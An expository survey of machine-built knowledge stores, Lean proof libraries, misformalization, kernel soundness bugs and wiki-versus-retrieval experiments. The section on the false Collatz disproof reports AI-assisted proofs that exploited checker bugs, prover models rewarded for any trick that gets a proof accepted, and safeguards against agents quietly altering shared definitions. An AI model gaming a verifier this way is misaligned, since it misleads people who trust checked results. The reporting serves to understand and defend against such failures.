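### What a triple leaves out

If an extractor reduces the true sentence "William McKinley represented Ohio in Congress in the 1880s" to the triple (Ohio, hasRepresentative, William McKinley), it drops the date, and a program that reads the triple as a current fact will give a false answer. A check against the source might well pass the triple, because the extractor hasn't invented anything.

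Conditions can disappear in the same way. The advice on honey may become (dog, canEat, honey), without its exception for puppies. Uncertainty can disappear too. NELL generated a relation called foodDecreasesRiskOfDisease, and a sentence about a small study suggesting that walnuts might protect the heart could be stored there as a plain fact. A probability like Knowledge Vault's only partly helps, since it estimates whether the triple is true but doesn't record that the study was small or that the sentence included "might". Disagreement is also lost when the graph allows only one value. If two reference works give different lengths for the Elbe, the reader sees only one of them.

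Petrov and colleagues express the general limit with an inequality from information theory:

*I*(*A*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

Here *X* is the original text, *Z* the record made from it, and *A* the answer to some future question. *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A record can't reveal more about the answer than the text does, and it will reveal less if the extractor dropped a detail needed to answer the question. Nobody knows at build time which details future questions will need.

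Some facts also have too many parts for a triple. The distance between two cities involves both cities and a number, so the model behind GPTKB 2.0 put one city in the name of the relation and produced (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). A program searching for distances between cities would have to know about this relation and a similar one for every other city.

Qualifiers solve part of this problem. Wikidata, the volunteer-edited graph that accompanies Wikipedia, lets editors add fields to a statement, such as a start date, an end date or the electoral district. With dates attached, the record of McKinley's seat in Congress is historically correct, and a one-value rule can allow one representative at a time. Wikidata can also keep two conflicting values, each with its own source. In Petrov and colleagues' database example, a status field marks Redis as active and Postgres as rejected,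 so the store keeps both facts distinct.

But a qualifier only helps if the extractor fills it in correctly and the program that answers the question uses it. More fields also mean more chances for error. And many conditions don't fit a standard field. A graph is unlikely to have a field for "recovering from surgery", for example, though it can easily have one for a dog's age.

A reader who follows a link to the source sentence can find whatever the fields leave out. GPTKB 2.0 can show how an entry was reached and which similar names were considered, but it has no references for its triples because they were not drawn from documents. NELL kept a summary of the evidence for each statement, so anyone who looked up "persistent cookies" could have seen that the source pages were about web browsers.

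## Libraries of computer-checked proofs

A theorem in a formal language has to state every condition it depends on, whereas a triple can leave out an exception, such as the one for puppies. A program can then check the theorem's proof step by step. Libraries of such theorems are checked more strictly than any encyclopedia or knowledge graph, and in 2026 machines began to write them on a very large scale.

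Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Lean's shared library, Mathlib, as the main reason to choose it. Mathlib held about 1.9 million lines of code in 2025. People wrote most of them, so Mathlib isn't strictly a machine-built store, but machine-written proofs routinely use its definitions and theorems.

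### From a statement to a checked theorem

The home page of Lean includes a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. With the names slightly changed, the definition and the statement look like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) := 1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor : ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

The first line defines a prime as a number *p* greater than 1 that no number *d* strictly between 1 and *p* divides. The theorem is that every *n* greater than 1 has a prime divisor. In the proof, if *n* is prime, it is its own prime divisor. Otherwise some smaller number greater than 1 divides *n*, and applying the same argument to that number gives a prime that divides both.

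A person or machine writes the proof with commands called tactics. One tactic, `grind`, searches for routine steps automatically. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses, and passes this proof to the kernel. The kernel treats a statement as a description of the form its proof must take. A proof of "A and B" must be a proof of A paired with a proof of B, and a proof of "if A, then B" must be a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If any part of the proof has the wrong form, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

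Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel has checked it, so errors elsewhere in Lean usually do no harm. The August release notes from Lean (2026) mention a bug in `grind` that in one case caused it to produce an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected.

After the kernel accepts a theorem, any later proof can cite it by name. Given the number 91 and a proof that 91 is greater than 1, `has_prime_factor` gives a proof that some prime divides 91, without anyone having to redo the two cases. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also uses this theorem.

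The kernel's *s* is very close to 100%, so the share of invalid proofs in the library stays near zero however unreliable the writer is. A model that fails nine times in ten can still fill a library with valid proofs. But the kernel's *f* is high, because it rejects any proof with a gap, even if the statement is true and the missing step would be obvious to a student.

### What the kernel's approval covers

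The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes a particular formal statement from particular axioms, so a reader who wants to rely on the result has to look at both.

Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, two statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick an element from anything that isn't empty, and items that a construction groups together become equal. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large collection of research problems in Lean, where a solution counts only if it needs no other axioms. This rule is needed because anyone can add an axiom. An author could declare Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list also shows whether an author has filled a gap with the placeholder `sorry`.

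A proof can use extra axioms for honest reasons. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said he could imagine a proof that assumes an important earlier result because that result is too hard to formalise. But he thought each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

The statement is harder to check, because no program can compare it with what somebody had in mind. Suppose the definition above omits the condition `1 < p`. Then 1 counts as prime, since no *d* lies strictly between 1 and 1. Because 1 also divides everything, `has_prime_factor` can be proved in one step by taking *p* = 1. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the formal statement is true. But despite its name, the theorem no longer has anything to do with prime factors. This is a misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal statement it stands for.

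### Weeks instead of years

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working on his own formal proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, congratulates the company on formalising the last remaining theorem on a well-known list of 100. The agents followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original argument, while Buzzard had chosen a more modern route.

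In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by company staff, completed the formal proof in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

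Mathematicians had already found larger holes in that proof. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *FORMATHEORIA* that about a hundred people wrote it over several decades, across hundreds of papers and books. One case remained unproved for more than twenty years after they announced the classification, until Aschbacher and Smith settled it in two volumes. Other mathematicians later repaired a second case that the original proof had omitted. Readers can miss such gaps because each knows only part of the literature and trusts the rest, whereas the kernel rejects any citation to a theorem that isn't in the library.

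Nie and colleagues used AI agents to formalise major parts of the same classification, working from the original books and papers. Their figures for earlier projects show how much the pace of formalisation has changed.

| Result | Proof written by | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem (one part of the classification) | People, in Rocq | 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres | People, in HOL Light and Isabelle | 11 years |
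| Liquid Tensor Experiment (one research theorem) | People, in Lean | About 18 months |
| Major parts of the classification | Nie and colleagues' agents, in Lean | About 7 months |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's agents, in Lean | 11 days |
| Full classification of finite simple groups | Axiom Math's agents | 24 days |

The projects differ in difficulty, and the later ones could build on larger libraries. Still, no human project on record comes close to those in the last two rows. Nie and colleagues' code alone exceeds 994,000 lines, more than half the size of Mathlib in 2025, though line count doesn't measure how much mathematics it contains.

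A failed proof attempt may mean that the published source has an error, such as a missing condition, but the translation into Lean may also be wrong, or the proof may need an earlier result that nobody has formalised yet. Nie and colleagues warn that these causes can be hard to tell apart at first, so their system keeps the surrounding text of each source for diagnosis and passes unresolved cases to people.

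### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them less than a day later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One wrong sign broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two were withdrawn too because they relied on a related construction, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to patch a proof or correct a statement.

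About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three that OpenAI withdrew did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. This is to be expected, since Lean's kernel catches errors such as a wrong sign in the middle of an argument. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 manuscripts without code is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found within a day.

However, a paper's Lean code may not check its main result. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the blog's count that, of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The kernel has therefore verified the corollary, while the proof of the full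 conjecture still rests on the written argument. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and according to the blog, the company seems to have released the papers before some of the formalizations were complete.

For most of the 290 theorems, the code at least states the main result. If it states the result faithfully and the proof uses only the standard axioms, the result is as certain as anything in Mathlib. But when the code is machine-written, someone has to confirm both points, and Xena notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release.

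### How formal statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* is a good place to study misformalization because many of its 7,559 statements have no proof yet. A proof often exposes a faulty statement, if only by being far too easy. The contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations and sorted them by where the error arose.

| Origin | Type | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | Lean parses an expression differently than the writer expected, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
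| Translation into Lean | Semantic | The writer overlooked how Lean defines an object or operation | 103 |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | The Lean version drops a condition or gets "for all" and "there exists" wrong | 140 |
| Source lacks detail | Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 |
| Source is wrong | Reporting | A typo or altered wording crept in as one text repeated another | 15 |
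| Source is wrong | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error or clearly isn't as intended | 1 |

Translation accounts for 87% of the total. A typical semantic error comes from a definition for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The contributors first wrote the condition as

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

so that for every natural number *i*, the coefficient of *x*ⁱ in the polynomial *f* has to be odd. This looks right. The polynomial 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 has the coefficients 1, 5 and 3, and all of them are odd. But in Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and from *x*³ upwards the coefficients of this one are 0, which is even. No polynomial at all meets the condition. The corrected version stops at the highest power that actually occurs:

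```
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Under the first version, the kernel would accept a proof that every polynomial with odd coefficients equals *x*, or has any other property, because no such polynomial exists to be a counterexample. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

Lean's arithmetic can mislead in similar ways. Subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions are consistent and make proofs more convenient, but they also give formulas a meaning, without warning, at values where a mathematician would consider them meaningless.

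People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, but a later audit of 100 statements from an early version found at least 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the intended problem. Four were impossible to prove, so they could never enter a library as theorems. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these would let somebody claim more than they had shown. The rate of errors that could lead to such overclaiming is therefore nearer 3% than 14%, although three cases are too few to measure it well, and a third of the sample were simple test statements.

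Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such defects by running a set of programs over 13 versions of five well-known collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs gave 4,833 warnings. Most of these mark only a suspicious pattern, such as a division with no visible guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some are false alarms. In 398 cases the programs proved there was a defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect can be counted several times and neither number is an error rate. The programs also can't detect a statement that is sensible but means something other than what was intended.

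One of the problems examined was wrong before anyone translated it. It gives the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. Taking *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 solves the equation and makes *u* = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula should have *x* and *u* swapped. A faithful translation would still be false, and a prover could search forever without finding a proof.

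Several methods reduce these errors. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are small tests and basic facts about definitions. A test that 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. The project also has automated provers try to prove and disprove its statements. When they succeed, it is usually because the statement was formalized incorrectly.

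Using a statement that others published earlier also helps, because an author who writes the statement and the proof together can drift towards a version that is easier to prove. After reports of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, a formal proof confirmed the result using a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. OpenAI likewise used the collection's statement, with only technical adaptations, for its proof that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time.

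### When a wrong definition sits at the bottom

A misformalized definition does more damage than a misformalized theorem that nothing else in the library uses. The theorem misleads whoever reads it, but the definition also changes the meaning of every theorem that mentions it.

Suppose an agent uses the faulty definition of odd coefficients to prove that all such polynomials have some property. A second theorem builds on the first, and a third combines the second with results about prime numbers. The kernel accepts each proof because the logic is valid. No contradiction appears, since no polynomial meets the definition and all three theorems are therefore vacuously true. The error may surface only when somebody tries to apply the third theorem to an actual polynomial and can't prove in Lean that it meets the definition.

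Nie and colleagues say a main hazard of their project is that a translation can compile while omitting an assumption or describing the wrong object, and Lean then gives no warning when later formalizations use it. Their formal library links 30,298 definitions, theorems and other declarations, directly or indirectly, to a single result, the Bender–Suzuki theorem. In a pilot test on ten passages from the literature, only six translations were correct before review. The sample is small, and the system does review its translations, but the test shows why translations that compile still need review.

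Reviewers compare each translation with the source and with the surrounding text, where authors often state their standing assumptions. The system also protects declarations that have passed review, so that an agent stuck on a hard proof cannot make its work easier by quietly altering a definition that thousands of others use.

Merging many sources is also difficult because two books may use one name for different objects, or define the same object in two ways. Even if each translation is faithful to its own book, the two may be incompatible. Someone then has to either prove that the two definitions are equivalent or change one of them, which mathematicians writing on paper often skip.

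In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They expect that such haste would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. One good reason to take this concern seriously is that errors in definitions spread. The agents can now produce a hundred thousand theorems in weeks, and if those theorems were valid but about slightly wrong objects, they would be harder to repair than a hundred.

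### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

So far the kernel itself has worked as intended. A soundness bug is a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof would undermine the whole library, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

According to the Collatz conjecture, starting with any positive whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong because it exploited a soundness bug.

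Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the bug in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When checking certain complicated definitions of data types, the kernel failed to inspect one part, which could contain an ill-formed expression. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault because another component checks that part first. Triggering it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, and the corrected release is dated the same day.

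Lean also has independent checkers, written by other people to recheck finished proofs. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did inspect the part that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and an expression was hidden in the one place where both checkers failed. That bug had recently been fixed, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

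This is another case of shared blind spots. The formula for two checkers gives the chance that both miss an accidental error, but an author trying to get a false proof accepted can look for errors that both miss. Even two checkers with unrelated faults then offer less protection than the formula suggests. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

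Training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a proof accepted, so a model can behave like such an author without bad intentions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a fault that made an older version of Lean report success without a proper check by the kernel.

### Can people trust a checker that fails?

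The Collatz episode was one of several. Seven soundness bugs were discovered in Rocq, an older proof assistant, in 2026. Lean's release notes from 22 July to 21 August describe at least eight faults that allowed, or could have allowed, a false proof. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), OpenAI's internal models found another, and an agent then built two working exploits for it. Nanoda caught both exploits, but it accepted a false proof based on a different bug fixed in the same release.

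A false proof can also appear to pass when the kernel has no fault. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug let the company make Lean display its usual check marks next to a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Critics can fairly conclude that a computer-checked proof isn't certain to be correct. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz affair on the blog Machine Logic, makes a similar point without gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

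Most of these failures occur only when somebody crafts an input to cause them. De Moura's account of the Collatz bug implies that a mathematician writing ordinary Lean code would never have triggered it. Such bugs are a serious problem for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from models trained to get proofs accepted, but much less of a threat to theorems that people and agents proved in the normal way. This is a better defence than the usual one, which is that the failures are few, public and fixable. "Few" has become harder to defend since the summer of 2026, although the number of reports rose partly because AI models had become good at finding old bugs.

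The developers recommend checking proofs from untrusted authors with a program called Comparator, which compares a proof with the statement it should establish and the axioms it may use. Comparator was unaffected by at least four of the summer's faults but affected by at least two, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. In the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the developers therefore urge anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

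The strongest part of the reply is that a library can be rechecked because it holds complete proofs. After fixing a kernel bug, its maintainers can run the corrected kernel over every theorem. Any proof that depended on the bug will fail, and the rest will pass. By contrast, if xAI found that Grok had been approving a certain kind of false claim, it would have to send Grokipedia's six million articles to another fallible judge. Rechecking doesn't catch misformalized statements, though. The faulty theorem about prime factors would pass any number of well-written kernels. On present evidence, such statements are a larger source of error in proof libraries than kernel bugs.

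### Proofs on demand

The kernel checks a new proof the same way it checks an old one, so a system that generates answers afresh can use the kernel too. *Formal Conjectures* tested models on 100 statements that were not open problems. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them on average when it had to write the proof in one go, and 68% when it could use Lean's tools and correct itself over several turns. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure rose from 26.5% to 62%. Few other kinds of question have a checker that a model can use while it works and that hardly ever approves a wrong answer.

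Such attempts can cost up to $100 per problem when an agent works over many turns, whereas citing a theorem from a library costs almost nothing. The user's question also has to be translated into Lean first. If a model does this on the spot, no specialist has reviewed the statement, no tests have checked its definitions, and the user may not be able to read it. The user may then have no way to tell whether the proof, though valid, answers the question.

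## Experiments comparing compiled stores with retrieval at query time

Most questions have no checker as reliable as Lean's kernel. For these, researchers have to test a prepared store and a search of the original documents on the same material to find out which gives better answers. Several have done so, mostly in 2026, and their results conflict.

### Sixty-five million prepared answers

PAQ, the 2021 collection of question-answer pairs, was an early large-scale test. Lewis and colleagues built it using four models in turn. The first picked the 10 million Wikipedia passages that people seemed most likely to ask about, and the second marked phrases in them that could serve as answers. The third wrote questions to fit those answers, and the fourth checked the answers.

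The strictness of this last check greatly affected accuracy. In a trial with 58 million unfiltered pairs, the lookup program RePAQ got 30.6% of a set of real search questions right. A lenient check, in which the fourth model saw the passage behind each question, left 32 million pairs and raised the score to 34.9%. The stricter check made the model search all of Wikipedia, which removed questions that make sense only alongside their passage, such as "Who won the final?" It left 14 million pairs, about a quarter of the original store, and RePAQ scored 44.3%.

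Some errors still got through, as the researchers found when they read 50 of the finished questions and judged that 82% accurately reflected their passage. In one faulty pair, the basketball player Mitch Richmond's shirt number, 2, appears as the number of jerseys he has.

On the final test, RePAQ answered 47.7% of questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for the original RAG system and 51.4% for FiD-large, the strongest search-and-read system of the time. On trivia questions, RePAQ trailed FiD-large by more than 15 points. Its main weakness was probably coverage, since in about a third of cases none of the 50 nearest stored pairs had the right answer.

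However, RePAQ was good at recognising when it had no match. When each system answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, RePAQ beat FiD-large by over ten points. This is why falling back on a slower model worked well. With FiD-large as the fallback, the store still answered 57% of the search questions itself, and the combination scored 52.3%. On trivia, the combination did very slightly worse than FiD-large alone. According to *QA Is the New KR*, a later system called QAMAT outperformed RePAQ and could also chain facts together.

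These systems gave answers of a few words. The recent experiments mostly test wikis, and some ask for several paragraphs.

### Three predictions about a wiki

Cochran published the most thoroughly documented of these experiments, and later corrected it. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled a wiki from 24 research papers, eight each on AI ethics and law, climate science, and precision medicine. It then answered 13 questions twice, once by browsing the wiki as an agent and once from the five top-ranked passages in a single search of the papers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria, without being told which system had produced each one.

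Cochran registered three predictions in advance, along with the rules for judging them. The first was that, on four questions that required several papers, the wiki would score at least two points higher both at connecting findings across papers and at organising the answer. Averaged over the two judges, it was 6.6 points ahead on connections but only 1.6 ahead on organisation, so under Cochran's rules the prediction was weakly supported. The lead on connections stays above 5.8 points whichever of the four questions Cochran leaves out.

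The second prediction was that RAG would stick to its sources at least as well as the wiki on three questions about a single fact. The prediction held by 0.67 points, but GPT-5.4 put RAG two points ahead while Gemini put the wiki 0.67 points ahead. Across all 26 answers, the two judges' rankings on this criterion were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The correlation was 0.81 for connecting papers, where the judges had something definite to count. The result is very weak evidence because the margin was small, there were only three questions, and the judges disagreed so much.

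The third prediction was that the wiki would take a lot of computation to build but little to query. The first half was right, but the wiki used about 21 times as many tokens per question as RAG, so the prediction failed.

Cochran expected eight of the 13 questions to favour the wiki and only three to favour RAG, so an average over all 13 would mean little. The wiki system also started answering 77 minutes before the registration was official, which breached procedure, but Cochran had fixed the questions and scoring criteria almost two days earlier and no judge had scored anything yet.

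### Splitting the question

A single search is poorly suited to a question that spans several papers, because all five passages it retrieves may come from one paper. Cochran therefore tried a variant in which Opus 4.7 first splits the question into two to five parts. The system searches for each part separately, pools the passages and writes one answer. For example, one of the 13 questions is whether attacks that reveal a model's training data can serve as evidence in copyright cases. Opus 4.7 might split it into one part on how reliable the attacks are and another on what the law requires.

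The scores in the table are averages over the two judges for the four multi-paper questions. The other rows cover all 13.

| | RAG, one search | RAG, split question | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting papers | 3.25 | 9.50 | 9.88 |
| Organisation | 7.88 | 9.38 | 9.50, then 9.12 |
| Tokens used | 78,000 | 491,000 | 1,651,000 |
| Total time | 3.3 minutes | 26.8 minutes | 22.0 minutes |
| Words per answer | 385 | 604 | 740 |

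(The judges scored the wiki's answers twice, once against each version of RAG.)

Splitting the question closed 94% of the gap in connecting papers and all of the gap in organisation, while using less than a third as many tokens as the wiki. Most of the wiki's advantage in the first comparison therefore seems to have come from the limits of a single search, which a retrieval system can overcome without compiling anything. The split version was slower than the wiki because it ran its searches one after another.

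Longer answers also got higher scores. A 740-word answer has more room for connections than a 385-word one, and Cochran didn't control for length, so the judges may partly have been rewarding length, in the split version as much as in the wiki.

### A scoring error that favoured the wiki

The first version of Cochran's paper also reported that the wiki's citations were much more reliable than RAG's. A model split the answers into single claims, and GPT-5.4 compared each cited claim with the passage it cited. It found support for 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of RAG's.

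The scoring program, however, had passed on only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. RAG's passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki's excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of RAG's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. Scoring reversed their order when GPT-5.4 was given the full passages: it found support for 53.8% of RAG's claims and 41.5% of the wiki's. The split version of RAG came last, with 32.4%.

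Cochran discovered the error by having two people label 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94. The original scorer matched one annotator's labels on 54 claims and the other's on 50. The corrected scorer matched them on 69 and 65, short of the 70 that Cochran had required in advance. The human labels showed that the passages supported 78% of RAG's cited claims and 78% or 86% of the wiki's, depending on the annotator. RAG had more claims with no support (16%, against 6% or 10%), but with only 50 claims sampled per system, that difference could easily be due to chance.

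Rerunning the faulty scorer changed only 10% to 14% of the verdicts and left the wiki well ahead, so a rerun would not have exposed the problem. In one case, the scorer marked a hazard ratio of 1.38 in a RAG answer as an error because it read 1.37 in the cited table. The table contained both figures, for two different definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

### When a wiki pays for itself

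Karpathy's idea of compiling knowledge once suggests that a wiki should eventually recover its cost. The number of questions this takes is:

break-even number = (extra build cost) / (saving per question)

If a wiki costs a million tokens more to build than a search index and saves 1,000 tokens on every question, it breaks even after 1,000 questions. Cochran's figures are:

| Tokens | RAG, one search | Wiki | Difference |
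|---|---|---|---|
| To build | 1,401,996 | 904,884,660 | 903,482,664 extra |
| Per question | 6,007 | 127,027 | −121,020 saved |

The formula gives 903,482,664 / −121,020, or about −7,500 questions. The negative result means there is no break-even point, and each question widens the gap between the wiki's total token use and RAG's. The split version of RAG used about 38,000 tokens per question, so the wiki never breaks even against that either.

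The build figure overstates the cost in money, because about 96% of the wiki's input tokens came from a cache, and providers bill cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal rate. Counting them at that rate reduces the build to between 136 and 161 million tokens. The wiki still wouldn't break even, because the saving per question is negative. Even if answering from the wiki used no tokens, it would save at most 6,007 per question and need at least 22,000 questions to break even, which is more than most people will ask about 24 papers.

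The wiki was expensive to query because an agent browsed it. The agent could take up to 30 turns to list and read pages, and the model reprocessed its growing input at every turn because Cochran had switched off caching for this step. A system that reads the wiki differently can have quite different costs.

### What compiling loses

The system in *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) puts a whole collection into the model's input once, rather than browsing, and keeps the processed result in memory, so each new question adds only a few dozen tokens. The answering model was Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a desktop Mac, and Claude Sonnet scored its answers from 1 to 5.

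On 30 articles about insurance and estate planning, this method scored 4.38 and RAG scored 4.08, mainly because RAG's search sometimes missed the right article. The articles came from a company's website and people had edited them, though Huerta counts them as an already compiled wiki. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well machine-compiled stores work.

In the larger test, Claude Sonnet compiled the documents on each of 17 topics into a wiki without seeing the questions. Each topic had 80 documents and 400 questions, making 6,800 questions in all. The documents were invented, so the model couldn't fill gaps from its training. Huerta asked Sonnet to keep 75%, 50% or 25% of the text, but it kept far less.

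| What the model reads | Share of text kept | Mean score | Answers with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, five excerpts | – | 3.63 | 17.7% |
| All 80 documents | 100% | 3.46 | 17.3% |
| Wiki, target 75% | 35.4% | 2.32 | 52.9% |
| Wiki, target 50% | 12.2% | 2.25 | 57.1% |
| Wiki, target 25% | 8.2% | 2.14 | 60.3% |
| Wiki, target 50%, after refinement | – | 3.18 | 24.8% |

More than half of the answers from the unrefined wikis failed completely, usually because the wiki no longer contained the fact. In 557 cases, the model got the lowest score when given all the documents, even though its input included the right passage, while RAG, using only a few excerpts, scored 4 or 5.

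Huerta's remedy is to test the wiki with one question per document and compile it again. For each question the wiki fails, a model looks up the missing facts in the source, and the next version must include them. One or two rounds, at $1 to $2 each, raised the average score by about a point. Adding random passages instead raised it by only 0.16, so the gain came from identifying what was missing.

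The refined wikis still scored lower than RAG, and their score of 3.18 probably overstates their quality, because Huerta measured it on the same 80 questions per topic that had guided the refinement. The refinement also removed some facts to make room for others, so it wouldn't help someone who asks about a removed fact. Huerta suggests testing with real users' questions, which would at least keep the facts that people ask for most.

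What the wikis did offer was speed. Answers began in under 0.4 seconds, compared with almost five seconds for RAG.

### Following links

The Tencent system that Ming and colleagues describe did much better. They tested it on three sets of 500 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, such as which of two films has the older director. The same model, GLM-5.1, wrote the answers for every system.

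The score is F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference is "December 1972", the answer "1972" has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so it scores 0.67. "It was in December 1972" contains the whole reference but scores only 0.57, because three of its five words are extra.

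| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.551 | 0.456 | 0.638 |
| RAG, one search | 0.764 | 0.611 | 0.815 |
| LightRAG, the best rival | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.847 |
| Agent searching ordinary passages | 0.778 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| Wiki, one search, no links followed | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.789 |
| Wiki without the error book | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| Full wiki system | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.911 |

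The full system beat all seven rivals, including LightRAG, which searches an index of names and relations. The variants are more informative because each changes only one part. When the model searched the wiki once and read the top pages, it did worse than ordinary RAG on all three sets. This fits Huerta's finding that compiled text alone is a poor substitute for the documents. When an agent could search repeatedly, it scored 6 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale with the wiki than with ordinary passages. This comparison is probably the fairest test of compiling in these experiments, because both sides used the same documents, agent and answering model.

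Ming and colleagues also used AuthTrace, a set of questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers. On questions that draw on four or more documents, the wiki scored 55.4 out of 100. The next-best system, HippoRAG 2, which searches a graph of triples, scored 46.5. On questions about a single document, HippoRAG 2 scored higher than the wiki, 78.3 to 76.0, apparently because the wiki's pages sometimes leave out small details. A model scored these answers. Three of the researchers rescored 240 of them without knowing which system had written each one, and they agreed with the model on 89.6% and ranked the systems in the same order.

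### The error book

The Tencent system keeps a running list, called the error book, of errors in its newly compiled pages. After each batch of documents, a program checks for structural faults such as broken links and badly formed references. A model compares facts with their cited sources and checks for contradictions between pages.

For each error, the system records a likely cause and a rule to prevent it. For example, if a page links to another that doesn't exist, the cause may be that the model never checked the index, and the rule is to link only to pages listed there. The system adds the rules from all open entries to the instructions for the next batch. It later rechecks the affected pages and closes the entry if the error is gone. A program repairs structural faults after every batch, and a model occasionally repairs the rest, such as unsupported facts.

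Without the error book, scores fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points. Most of the gain from using it may come from working links rather than more accurate pages, because only 6% to 13% of the errors it recorded were unsupported facts and 2% to 7% were contradictions. Ming and colleagues didn't test link repairs and factual corrections separately.

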